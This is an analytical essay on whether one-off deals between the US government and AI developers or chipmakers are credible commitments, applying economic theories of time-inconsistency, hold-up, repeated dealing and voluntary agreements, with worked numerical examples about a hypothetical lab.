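# Are One-off Deals Between Governments and AI Firms Credible Commitments?

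## What a negotiated arrangement is and what makes a promise credible

A negotiated arrangement, or deal, is a set of terms that a government negotiates with one or more named firms. Governments have long used deals to rescue banks and settle lawsuits, and the United States now uses them for much of its policy on artificial intelligence. Most of the firms in these AI deals are either frontier developers (or labs), which train the most capable AI models, or the chipmakers that supply them.

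Recent deals vary considerably in form. In an export licence deal in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD gained permission to sell certain AI chips to China and agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), a voluntary pledge in which they agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, as reported in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each been through a review in which they negotiated with several federal agencies before the wide release of their newest models, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

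The credibility of such deals matters because the United States has few alternatives. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the Accord as a stopgap for legislation that President Trump opposes. If developers keep their commitments even when doing so is against their interests, deals could achieve part of what a law would, and sooner. If they do not, deals may do harm, because firms that expect the terms to change have a reason to hold out for easier ones, and those whose business depends on a few officials have a reason to seek their favor.

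### Deals, rules and contracts

Legislatures pass statutes, and agencies issue general regulations under those statutes, in the United States usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Both are rules that bind a whole class of firms, including firms that took no part in the drafting and firms that do not exist yet. The European Union's AI Act is a rule in this sense, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) treats it as the clear counterexample to the voluntary approach of several other jurisdictions.

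An ordinary purchase contract resembles a deal more closely because it names its parties, but the government's role in it is that of a customer. It pays for goods or services, and either side can usually go to court if the other breaks the contract. In the deals discussed here, the government bargains with its powers as a regulator, offering a licence, lighter regulation or a quick decision. These offers rest on officials' discretion, which is the power to decide each case on its merits and to change the terms later.

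In their work on the 2008 financial crisis, the legal scholars Steven Davidoff and David Zaring call this "regulation by deal". Their abstract, reprinted in *Davidoff & Zaring on the government’s response to the financial crisis*, describes officials who pushed the limits of their statutory authority to make a series of ad hoc deals, and who then decided to seek legislation. The deals were attractive because they were fast, but they gave up the notice, public comment and slower pace of ordinary rulemaking.

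Some scholars doubt that deals and rules are different. The Regulatory Review's *Revisiting the Nature of Regulation* argues that all regulation rests on agreement. American car safety rules look like commands, but on this account they follow earlier agreements between the regulator and the manufacturers' associations. Meta's privacy duties after the Cambridge Analytica affair came from a settlement that, in effect, rewrote the legal framework for one company. If this argument is right, the choice between a deal and a rule matters less than people suppose.

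The argument fairly describes how terms are set, but credibility depends more on what happens afterwards. Once a car safety standard is in force, a carmaker that took no part in the negotiations must still meet it, and the regulator cannot informally waive it for a favoured manufacturer. Even the essay describes regulation as negotiable only "in certain segments, at certain times".

Rules can't be fully trusted either, because a legislature can loosen the laws it passes. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, gives the example of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, which the US Congress passed to force itself to balance the budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. Congress exempted some crucial programmes, rewrote the schedule of cuts in 1987, and ended 1991 with a deficit of $265 billion. A rule is still harder to loosen than a deal, though only by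 degree, because more people have to agree to the change and they mostly have to do it in public.

### How deals differ

Deals differ mainly in who promises what to whom, whether outsiders can read the terms, whether a breach carries a penalty, and who can change the terms. The table shows these four features for the three AI deals and, for comparison, Meta's privacy settlement.

| Deal | What each side promises | Public terms? | Penalty for breach | Who can change the terms |
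|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export bargain | Firms: a share of revenue. Government: export licences | In outline | Loss of licences | Mainly the government |
| The Accord | Firms: controls, audits, board oversight. Government: no stated return | Yes | None announced | Each firm, in how it carries them out |
| Pre-release review | Firms: access to a model before release. Government: a review of limited length | The order is public; the talks with each lab were private | None stated, though officials threatened export controls | The government |
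| Meta's privacy settlement | Firm: product reviews, a security programme, a board committee. Government: an end to the case | Yes | Fines | Either side, through a formal proceeding |

Firms may face penalties even where the penalty column is empty. Trump's June 2026 order made participation in pre-release review voluntary and set its length at up to a month (Newsday, 2026). Yet Axios found that companies felt strong pressure to keep the government happy, because officials had just imposed export controls on Anthropic. Companies therefore faced a real threat of a penalty for refusing, though no document stated it. An unwritten penalty may frighten a firm more than a fixed fine would, but neither the firm nor anyone else can tell in advance what will trigger it.

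It can also be unclear whether the government has promised anything. After OpenAI announced its release, the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, so it had given no approval to stand by later. Trump posted the text of the Accord and signed it "as president", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but the reported commitments are all the companies', so it is unclear what, if anything, his signature promised on the government's behalf.

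### Two promises and three tests

A deal normally contains two promises, and either can fail without the other. The firm promises safety behaviour, meaning what a developer does to reduce risk, such as testing its models, securing them against theft, admitting outside evaluators, or delaying a release. The government promises access to something the firm wants, leniency, or that the terms will not change. Sometimes the government only hints at its promise, as when firms sign a pledge in the hope of avoiding a law, but the firms still act on the hint.

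A promise is a credible commitment when others can expect the promiser to keep it because the promiser would be worse off breaking it. Sánchez-Cuenca explains why this is hard to achieve. One party promises to return a favour tomorrow if the other does something for it today. Once the first party has received the favour, it gains by breaking its promise. The second party can foresee this, so it does nothing, and both lose the benefit of the exchange.

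A promiser can make a promise credible in two ways. It can remove its option to break the promise, as Hernán Cortés did when he sank his boats so that neither he nor his men could withdraw. Or it can keep the option and attach a penalty to it. Sánchez-Cuenca's example is a dieter who signs a paper letting his boss cut his wages by 5 per cent for each extra kilo. Nearly all AI deals are of the second kind. A lab that has trained a model can release it whatever the lab has signed, so the credibility of a promise not to release it depends on what the lab would lose by doing so.

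On this view, a promise to do what one would have done anyway is not a commitment. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle had counted plans that nobody has a reason to abandon as "motivational commitments", but Sánchez-Cuenca replies that a commitment requires some temptation to break it. The narrower definition is more useful for AI, because labs already test their models partly for commercial reasons and a signed promise to keep testing may add nothing.

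It is also not enough for people to believe a promise. In *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, the legal scholar Law (2005) separates effective commitments, which constrain their maker, from persuasive ones, which need only convince others. In eighteenth-century Britain, Sir Robert Walpole set up a "sinking fund", which Law says was meant to convince the public that the state would repay its debt. The public was convinced, but politicians raided the fund for other uses. Law calls a commitment credible even if it is merely persuasive. The definition above also requires a real cost behind the belief, because a safety pledge that reassures the public but leaves the lab free to do as it likes may be worse than no pledge.

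Two companies can make their promises to each other credible by writing a contract that the state will enforce. The state's own promises have no such outside enforcer, and its courts are at best a partial substitute. Sánchez-Cuenca, citing the political scientist Terry Moe, also points out that the officials who made a promise may change their minds, and that their successors, who never made it, may not keep it.

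Three tests follow, and they apply to both promises.

Whether others can see a breach depends heavily on how the promise is worded. In December 2026 the Accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, which is easy to check. But the agreement sets no deadline for finishing the audit, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore let an audit drag on for a year without breaking its promise.

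A promise is more credible if the promiser would lose something by breaking it, such as money, a licence, or a reputation it needs for its next bargain. The loss has to result from the breach, because a loss that a lab expects whatever it does gives it no reason to keep its promise.

A promise is less credible when the promiser can rewrite the terms alone, because it never has to break them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) marks down the labs' voluntary commitments partly for this reason, citing Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's own safety rules) without consulting government bodies or outside safety researchers. Governments also change terms alone. President Biden ordered AI companies to share safety test results, and President Trump cancelled the requirement.

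Deals that pass all three tests are likely to be rare because, as Sánchez-Cuenca proposes, the more credible a commitment is, the less likely anyone is to make it. Whatever makes a promise hard to escape also makes it hard to enter. If a few executives and officials can settle terms in an afternoon, they can abandon them just as quickly. In law, the same trade-off appears as the promiser's fear of overcommitment, of being bound in unforeseen circumstances. That fear is reasonable in a field that changes as fast as AI, and a government that insists on tight terms should expect fewer firms to sign.

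### An invented example: testing in return for a licence

Suppose a lab, Tern, wants to ship advanced chips to a data centre it is building abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that grants export licences, agrees to license the shipments for three years. In return, Tern promises that an outside evaluator will test each new model for thirty days before release.

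Some broken promises are easier to detect than others. If Tern releases a model with no test at all, the evaluator will know, and so will BIS if the evaluator is free to tell it. A poor test is much harder to spot. Tern might hand over an early version of the model or withhold the tools that customers will get. It might also use the model inside the company for months and argue that this was not a "release". Some breaches by the government are hard to detect too. Tern will notice if BIS revokes the licence, but if its next application takes nine months, it may never learn whether BIS was punishing it or was just slow.

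Suppose skipping the test gets a model to market a month early and earns Tern an extra $40 million, while the licence is worth $300 million. BIS would find about half of all breaches and revoke the licence in two-fifths of the cases it found. A breach would therefore give Tern a one-in-five chance of losing the licence, an expected loss of $60 million. Because this is more than the $40 million gain, Tern would run the test if it considered only the money.

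Now make the government less reliable. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that BIS will pull the licence anyway, over some quarrel that has nothing to do with testing. In those cases Tern loses the licence however well it behaves, so its own breach matters only in the other 60 per cent. The expected penalty drops to 0.6 × $60 million, or $36 million, and skipping the test pays. In general, Tern keeps its promise when

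(1 − *u*) × *d* × *r* × *L* > *G*

where *u* is the chance of losing the licence for unrelated reasons, *d* the chance that BIS detects a breach, *r* the chance that it revokes the licence once it has, *L* the value of the licence and *G* the gain from skipping the test. The two promises turn out to be tied together. Discretion gives BIS its threat (a high *r*), but discretion used erratically (a high *u*) takes the threat away again.

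The other terms can change too. *L* shrinks as the chips arrive. Once half the licence's value has been used up, the expected penalty is $30 million even under a perfectly reliable government, so Tern's promise stops being credible before the licence runs out. *r* may be lower than officials suggest, because revoking the licence also hurts an American exporter. Reputation makes Tern's promise more credible if customers or investors would punish a lab for skipping its tests.

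The last test depends on how the deal is drafted. If the deal requires testing "in line with Tern's safety policy", Tern can cut the thirty days of testing to five by editing the policy. If BIS writes the thirty days, the choice of evaluator and the version of the model into the licence as conditions, Tern needs BIS's consent to change them. But US export regulations allow BIS to revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice or anyone's consent, so even the well-drafted version binds Tern much more tightly than it binds the government.

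### What stable safety behaviour would look like

If a lab tests its models while it is well funded, ahead of its rivals and on good terms with the government, that is very weak evidence that the deal it signed affects its behavior, because it might have tested them anyway. Better evidence comes from whether the lab keeps its promise when doing so starts to hurt the lab, or when nobody is asking for it any more.

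A change of government is one such moment. When the Trump administration dropped the duty to report test results, a lab with stable habits would have kept sharing them with officials. A rival's release is another. If a competitor launches a stronger model, a lab loses customers with every day of testing. A lab with stable habits would still give outsiders thirty days of access to its next model and the one after. A loss of revenue tests whether a company cuts its safety staff and its evaluators' contracts before other things. Losing the licence is also a test. If Tern stops testing the week its licence ends, the deal did work, but only while the licence lasted.

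Evidence of this kind is hard to gather. Shocks are rare, several can happen at once, and a lab that doesn't change its behavior during one may have had private reasons not to. Comparing it with similar labs outside the deal would help, but there are few of those when nearly all the leading labs have signed.

A stable commitment should maintain the level of protection but allow the methods to change, provided that someone other than the lab has to agree to the change. A testing protocol written for the models of 2026 may be close to useless two years later, and a lab that still followed it exactly would be keeping its promise while providing little protection.

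## Theory of the government's promise: discretion, broken terms and repeated dealing

A lab that needs the government's consent before it changes its testing has to trust the government with that power. Tern, the hypothetical lab, faced a 40 per cent chance that officials would revoke its licence over an unrelated dispute. Economists and political scientists have studied for half a century why this kind of risk can be high even when officials mean well, and what might lower it. Their theory is mainly about the government's promise. It applies to the firm's promise only indirectly, because a lab that expects the government to break its word has less reason to keep its own.

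### Why sincere promises fail

Kydland and Prescott (1977) made the standard argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They imagined a government that wants what its citizens want, knows exactly what its actions will do, and at each moment chooses whatever is best from then on. They showed that such a government will typically do worse than one that follows a well-chosen rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need the dams. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. Builders foresee this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. A promise is time-inconsistent when it is best to make today but no longer best to keep once the other side has acted.

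The general argument needs two periods. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the government's policy in each, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the firms' decisions. Social welfare, *S*, depends on all four. Firms look ahead, so *x*₁ depends on both the first-period policy they see and the second-period policy they expect.

When the second period arrives, *x*₁ is history. The government adjusts *p*₂ until a small further change would do no good:

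∂*S*/∂*p*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*p*₂) = 0

The left-hand side adds the direct effect of the policy to its effect through what firms do in that period. A government that could fix *p*₂ at the outset would solve a longer equation:

∂*S*/∂*p*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*p*₂) + (∂*x*₁/∂*p*₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0

The extra term measures how much the expected policy affects firms' early decisions, *x*₁, and how much that change affects welfare. It drops out in the second period because firms have already made those decisions. The two equations give the same answer only if firms ignore future policy in their early decisions, or if changes in those decisions don't affect welfare.

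In an AI deal, *x*₁ might be a lab's spending on a secure facility for its models, and *p*₂ the treatment the lab receives a year later. An official deciding then how best to use her powers will take the facility as given. She may tighten the terms for a good reason, perhaps to win another safety concession. But a lab that has watched this happen may decide not to build the next facility.

People see the problem more easily in some fields than in others. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, yet few would abolish patents for that reason, because doing so would obviously discourage future inventors. Kydland and Prescott thought the energy debates of the 1970s paid less attention to this kind of effect. Supporters of a tax on "excessive" oil profits argued correctly that it could not affect past investment, but Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies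 expecting such measures were already investing less.

Their best-known application is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government with discretion is therefore tempted to create surprise inflation, but people learn to expect it, and the country ends up with more inflation and the same unemployment. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that economists found this striking because the problem arises even in a society of identical households, not just under a greedy despot, so better officials would not solve it.

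Threats can fail for the same reason as promises. If all six signatories of the Accord missed a deadline together, the government might well find that extending it was the best remaining option. Companies that expected an extension would have less reason to hurry.

### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

Broken terms do most damage when one side has already spent money it cannot recover. Demanding new terms at that point is called hold-up. Suppose Tern's data centre costs $200 million to build, will earn $300 million if the licensed chips arrive on the agreed terms, and is worth nothing without them. Before building, Tern would refuse any new charge above $100 million. After building, it has lost the $200 million either way, so it would pay almost $300 million to keep the licence. It would therefore pay a charge of $150 million, even though that would leave it $50 million worse off than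 if it had never built. If Tern expects such a charge, it will not build the data centre.

Raymond Vernon described the same shift, which became known as the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and their host countries. A government that wants a mine has little bargaining power at first because the company can dig elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has sunk its shafts, it cannot take them away, and the government adds taxes and conditions.

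A data centre is as hard to move as a mine, but other parts of an AI company are easier to move. Researchers can change countries, and engineers can copy a trained model to another site. Bargaining power may also shift from the government to the lab. If an agency builds its work around one lab's models, switching becomes expensive, and the lab can then hold up the government by demanding better terms.

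Safety measures carry their own hold-up risk. A lab that delays a release by a month in return for lighter treatment later has fully kept its promise and cannot recover the month, while the government has yet to keep its own. A lab that distrusts the government would sensibly prefer measures it can stop at short notice, such as an evaluator on a monthly contract, to ones it must pay for in advance. But some of the most useful protections, including secure buildings and hardware, are expensive and irreversible.

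Foreign investors now have a partial remedy. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that governments can no longer easily renegotiate contracts when investors object, because international investment agreements protect those investors. A government therefore has to get the contract right the first time, including what happens if circumstances change. American labs bargaining with their own government lack this remedy, because investment treaties protect only foreign investors.

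### When repeated dealing is enough

A government that deals with the same firms year after year has something to lose by breaking its word. Suppose that breaking a deal brings it a one-time gain *G*, compared with keeping the deal, but that firms then refuse to deal with it again, so it loses a benefit *B* in every later period. Suppose also that the government values a benefit next period at only a fraction *δ*, called the discount factor, of the same benefit now.

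The breach therefore costs the government *δB* + *δ*²*B* + *δ*³*B* and so on, which adds up to *δB*/(1 − *δ*). It keeps its word if this is at least as large as *G*. Rearranged, the condition is

*δ* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *B*)

If *G* = 60 and *B* = 20, the threshold is 60/80, or 0.75. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 is well above it. It values the future of the relationship at 180, three times what it would gain by cheating.

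Now suppose that the officials have only a 0.8 chance of still being in office next period, and that they place no value on benefits their successors will enjoy. Their effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Future benefits are now worth about 51 to them, less than the 60 they can take today, so the deal fails even though they are as honest and patient as before. The deal holds only if their chance of still being in office is at least five in six.

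The calculation also assumes that firms never forgive. If they resume dealing after three periods, even the secure government loses only about 49 by breaking its word, so it cheats. Cheating becomes unprofitable only if they stay away for four periods. AI companies seem unlikely to do this. An exporter can't boycott the only agency that grants its licences, and if the government breaks its word to one lab, the lab's rivals may be glad to take its place.

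Medieval lenders had the same weakness. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) cite research showing that medieval states mostly honoured their debts, but that major repudiations followed when a second, more plentiful source of money appeared. For example, Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale.

Rulers can also become less patient, especially in wartime. Wars threatened the survival of early modern rulers, and a ruler who may not survive the year puts little value on cheap loans in ten years' time, so the discount factor tends to fall just when lenders most need it to be high. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, but refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their principal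 back until 1628. James and his son were always short of money, which gave them good reason to protect their credit but also led them to take what they could at once.

A military crisis could do the same to an AI deal, as could a belief among officials that one country was about to gain a decisive lead in AI. In either case, the gain from breaking the terms would look large compared with the value of the future relationship.

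### Institutions that restrain a government

If reputation fails under pressure, something else has to hold the government to its terms. North and Weingast argue that in England this was the settlement that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Until then, the Crown could issue its own rules, enforce them in its own courts and dismiss judges who ruled against it. Afterwards, it needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer remove judges at will.

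Parliament also earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, which left the king less choice each year about whether to pay. In 1694 the subscribers to a large government loan became the Bank of England. Because the Bank handled the government's loan accounts, a government that stopped paying interest on old loans would have trouble drawing on new ones. Lenders who might once have reacted one by one now had a body that would react for all of them, which the AI labs do not have.

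Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Because lenders were supplying far more money at lower interest rates, North and Weingast infer that they had come to trust the government. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one country during a war and a period of financial innovation. North and Weingast accept that economic conditions also contributed to the growth in borrowing.

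England's solution would be awkward to copy for AI. Parliament represented wealth holders, so the people to whom the Crown made its promises gained a veto over changing them. Giving labs a similar veto over changes to their own safety terms would make the government's promise very credible, but it would also be regulatory capture, the steering of public decisions towards the interests of the firms they are meant to govern. A restraint on officials therefore has to come from someone other than the firms, such as a legislature or a court.

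The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, in a 1991 essay on government commitment, treated commitment as a reduction in discretion. Sánchez-Cuenca finds this too narrow because it leaves out promises backed by a penalty. The difference matters in AI, where officials may need to act quickly. A licence that BIS could never revoke would be dangerous if the chips reached unauthorised users. If BIS could instead revoke the licence at any time, but had to pay compensation unless the firm had broken the terms, officials could still act in an emergency and a casual breach would be expensive.

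Telephone regulation offers a closer parallel than the promises of kings. A company that has laid its cables will keep running them as long as prices cover its day-to-day costs, so a regulator can please voters by forcing prices down to that level. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, call this danger administrative expropriation and studied it in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They looked for restraints on the regulator's discretion, restraints on changing the regulatory system itself, and institutions able to enforce both. All three are needed because a minister can replace a strict pricing formula unless there is a ban on doing so, and can ignore the ban unless a court will uphold it.

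Levy and Spiller found that a wide range of regulatory procedures could work as long as something restrained arbitrary action by officials. A later essay, *The Institutions of Regulation*, concludes that rules on prices, subsidies and entry show their full effect, good or bad, only once those restraints are in place. For AI, this suggests that the length of a test or the size of a revenue share is secondary while officials can still change either at will.

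Even a restrained regulator can change its terms, as Britain's did. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, trace Britain's commitment to its courts' habit of upholding contracts. They interpret regulators' gradual tightening of the limits on British Telecom's prices largely as a response to more competition and better cost and demand conditions.

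American AI deals mostly lack these restraints. BIS can revoke a licence on its own, and a president can withdraw the order that set up pre-release review. Courts may offer some protection, depending on whether a deal counts as a contract.

Even strong restraints are never absolute. Sánchez-Cuenca points to Article 79 of the German constitution, which bars amendments to certain provisions but does not protect itself from amendment. Giving an independent agency more freedom to make decisions makes the government's promise more credible, but also makes it easier for the agency to act against the government that created it.

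### The case for discretion

Giving up discretion also has risks, because a mistaken rule that is hard to change is also hard to correct. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might legislate economic policy rules that took effect only after two years, except in emergencies. A two-year delay would be far too long for rules on AI testing, where methods quickly become outdated.

Halac and Yared (2014) model the trade-off with a government that is tempted to overspend but also sees economic shocks that others cannot see. No rule can provide for every shock, so some discretion may be best, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government is responding to a shock or giving in to temptation. A lab that loses its licence for reasons of national security has the same problem, because it cannot check those reasons, even if they are excellent.

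Officials also learn by regulating. Hurwitz and Manne (2023) describe regulation as a process of discovery, in which an agency does more than fill in details that Congress lacked the information to settle. On this view, a series of deals could teach the government what it needs to know to write a good rule. For example, a deal with one lab might show that thirty days is too short to test some kinds of model and longer than necessary for others.

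In *Agency Threats*, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2011) defends officials who use threats instead of law when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. These threats include warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which officials tell firms to change course or face action. Wu argues that without them, an agency must either make lasting law based on poor information or leave the industry alone during a critical period. He thinks threats are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

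Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that this is a false choice. An agency short of facts can hold workshops, open an inquiry, or start writing a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary, and American law allows faster rulemaking in emergencies. Brito also uses one of Wu's examples against him. In 2004 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission announced four "Internet Freedoms" in a speech. The agency then investigated a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the investigation without admitting wrongdoing. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the agency had no authority to enforce a policy statement based largely on that speech.

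Brito is right that an agency can gather facts without threatening anyone. He is less convincing about speed, because a lab can release a new model long before an inquiry ends. Wu's argument best supports temporary discretion, since it justifies bargaining only until officials have learned what they need.

They may still put off the switch. *Dynamic commitment and imperfect policy rules* analyses a government that can commit itself later if it does not do so now. The option to wait favours whichever system is already in place, and more so when uncertainty is greater. By this reasoning, uncertainty about AI would lead the United States to keep its deals and the European Union to keep its rules, so officials who cite uncertainty to defend deals are partly defending the system they already have.

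Officials can also keep their discretion but use it in a way that an AI lab can predict. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recommend that regulators begin with persuasion, move up a pyramid of harsher measures only if a firm fails to cooperate, and move back down when it improves. They call this tit-for-tat, a strategy that is "provokable but forgiving", and argue that a regulator with severe sanctions in reserve will rarely have to use them. In Tern's terms, such a regulator is very likely to punish a breach and very unlikely to punish anything else.

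### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Responsive regulation depends on a credible threat, repeated contact and outsiders who can monitor both sides. AI deals meet these conditions unevenly.

American officials can hurt an AI company, as the export controls on Anthropic showed. But Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a graded series of sanctions, and without an AI safety statute officials have little between a stern phone call and a measure that could cripple a business. A lab might reasonably guess that the government would never use such a severe measure over a late test report.

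Many deals also rely on rewards, such as a licence. In *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite (2002) argues that rewards work less well in regulation than in markets. Firms in a competitive market gain most by competing, but a regulator usually faces no competitor, so firms are more inclined to look for ways to exploit the rules. This argument is theoretical, but it fits cases where a chipmaker can gain more from one favourable licence than from months of careful compliance.

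Repeated contact is the easiest condition to meet. There are few leading labs, they release new models often, and they will need things from the government for years. The weakness is that government officials leave and take their memory of the bargain with them. Tit-for-tat breaks down if a new official does not know, or does not care, that a lab kept its word to their predecessor. Written terms and a public record of each side's conduct would help.

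The shortage of outside watchers is the most serious gap. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the close cooperation they recommend also makes capture and corruption more likely. Their remedy, "tripartism", gives citizens' associations a role in regulation alongside the agency and the firm. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". The private talks that precede a model's release exclude third parties. An auditor whom the lab hires and pays is a weak substitute, and has no reason to report on the government's conduct.

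Secrecy also protects officials who misuse their power. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, argues that informal, private threats are the hardest to observe, and that American courts learn of them only when someone sues, which is rare. He would still allow such threats, because they can work, but would make routine communications between officials and companies more open. The Trump administration's recent conduct supports his worry. *The New Jawboning* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) criticises the administration for sending warning letters to Apple and the major credit-card networks and for threatening holders of broadcast licences. It describes these actions as attempts to control speech, which is far from the problem of technical uncertainty that Wu had in mind.

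### What the models assume

Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal, but officials dealing with AI disagree about how to weigh safety, speed and advantage over China. A new administration may change a deal because voters wanted something different. An institution that keeps officials from giving in to the temptation to break a deal will also obstruct changes that voters wanted. For this reason, Sánchez-Cuenca objects to commitments that put policy outcomes beyond the reach of democratic politics.

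The repeated-dealing condition shows when keeping its word is in a government's interest, but not whether the deal is a good one. Suppose that officials are lenient with the labs, and the labs reward them with political support and well-paid jobs. If *B* is the value of those favours to the officials, a high discount factor makes this arrangement stable too. The inequality also assumes that *G* and *B* are known and constant, and that firms can recognise a breach. For an AI deal, any figures used in it are guesses.

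Most of the evidence behind the theory is about investment. English lenders already wanted to lend and telephone companies already wanted to build, so secure terms let them go ahead. But AI labs may want to spend less on safety than the public would like, and secure terms alone do not change that. A lab with a guaranteed licence might test more, because it can plan years ahead, or less, because it no longer fears losing the licence.

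## Theory of the firm's promise: the threat of law and the value of waiting

Even a lab that trusts the government needs a reason to spend money on safety that no law requires. Economists have studied the same problem in pollution control, where governments have signed many voluntary agreements with companies, and they usually conclude that the companies are trying to avoid a law. How much a firm promises and how long the promise lasts both depend on the legislative threat, which is the chance, as the firm sees it, that a binding law will follow if voluntary action fails.

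### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, set out the standard model. A regulator offers a firm an agreement, and if the firm refuses, the legislature may pass a law instead. The firm accepts if

*A* ≤ *p* × *C*

where *A* is the cost of the agreement, *p* the chance that the law passes and *C* what the law would cost the firm.

If a testing law would cost Tern $100 million and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, Tern will accept a deal that costs up to $30 million. Suppose it signs one that costs $20 million, and an election then cuts the chance of a law to 10 per cent. Dropping the deal would expose Tern to an expected cost of only $10 million, so the promise is no longer worth keeping, even though neither the deal nor the risks of Tern's models have changed.

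A stronger threat should therefore lead to more safety. In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that firms generally pollute less when a law is more likely, and that a likely enough law can (but need not) bring pollution down to the level that is best for society.

A deal can also be stricter than the odds of a law alone would justify, because a firm that chooses its own methods may comply more cheaply. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, gives voluntary action a lower cost per unit for this reason. If Tern could test at half the cost a law would impose, its $30 million would pay for 60 per cent of the testing the law would require.

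The rule optimistically assumes that signing removes the threat of a law. If Tern expects a 10 per cent chance of a law even after it signs, the deal lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points and is worth at most $20 million. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2017), which compares environmental agreements in four countries, argues that firms are unlikely to act if they fear later rules. This is a difficulty for American AI deals, because a president or an agency cannot promise that Congress won't pass a law.

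A lab's decision to sign also depends on its rivals. A law would bind every developer, so if a deal prevents one, the labs that refused to sign benefit as much as those that signed. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can prevent an agreement altogether. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faced a tax if it missed a joint target, and found that some firms would still take part. The frontier labs may be better placed than most industries to reach a deal, because there are so few of them that each can see that a deal might collapse without it.

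### When a stronger threat produces less

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) showed that making the threat as strong as possible can backfire, although the simple rule implies that officials should always do so. In the paper's model, the legislature considers a law only if an advocacy group pays for a campaign. The industry moves first and can do just enough voluntarily that the campaign isn't worth paying for.

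Suppose the law would demand 100 units of safety and a campaign costs the group as much as 10 units are worth to it. The industry's costs rise with the square of what it does, so a third of the standard costs it only a ninth as much as the whole. The results depend on the chance that the law passes once the group has campaigned:

| Chance of the law | Units needed to stop the campaign | Cost of those units, as a share of the law's cost | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's best choice |
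|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33 | 11% | 15% | Act |
| 50% | 80 | 64% | 50% | Do nothing |
| 90% | 89 | 79% | 90% | Act |

When the chance of a law is 15 per cent, the group is easy to discourage, so a modest effort is worthwhile for the industry. At 50 per cent, the industry would have to do most of what the law demands to discourage the group, and it prefers to risk the law. At 90 per cent, the law is so likely that the industry may as well do nearly all of what it demands and avoid the rest. Officials who raised the threat from 15 to 50 per cent would therefore lose the voluntary effort they already had.

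Lyon and Maxwell offered this as one explanation of why American companies were cutting greenhouse emissions while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. It would also fit AI companies that sign pledges under a president who opposes AI legislation. The pledges may be cheap insurance against an unlikely but expensive law. However, the model treats the industry as a single actor, so it leaves out free-riding.

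### When forestalling a law helps the public

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) had earlier studied firms that use voluntary restraint to keep consumers out of politics. Organising is a burden for consumers, so firms can deter them by restraining themselves enough in advance. The paper also reports that American firms released fewer toxic chemicals as membership of conservation groups grew.

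This can be good for everyone. In the first row of the table, a campaign would have brought the public 15 units on average and cost the equivalent of 10. The industry's voluntary effort brings 33 units without a campaign.

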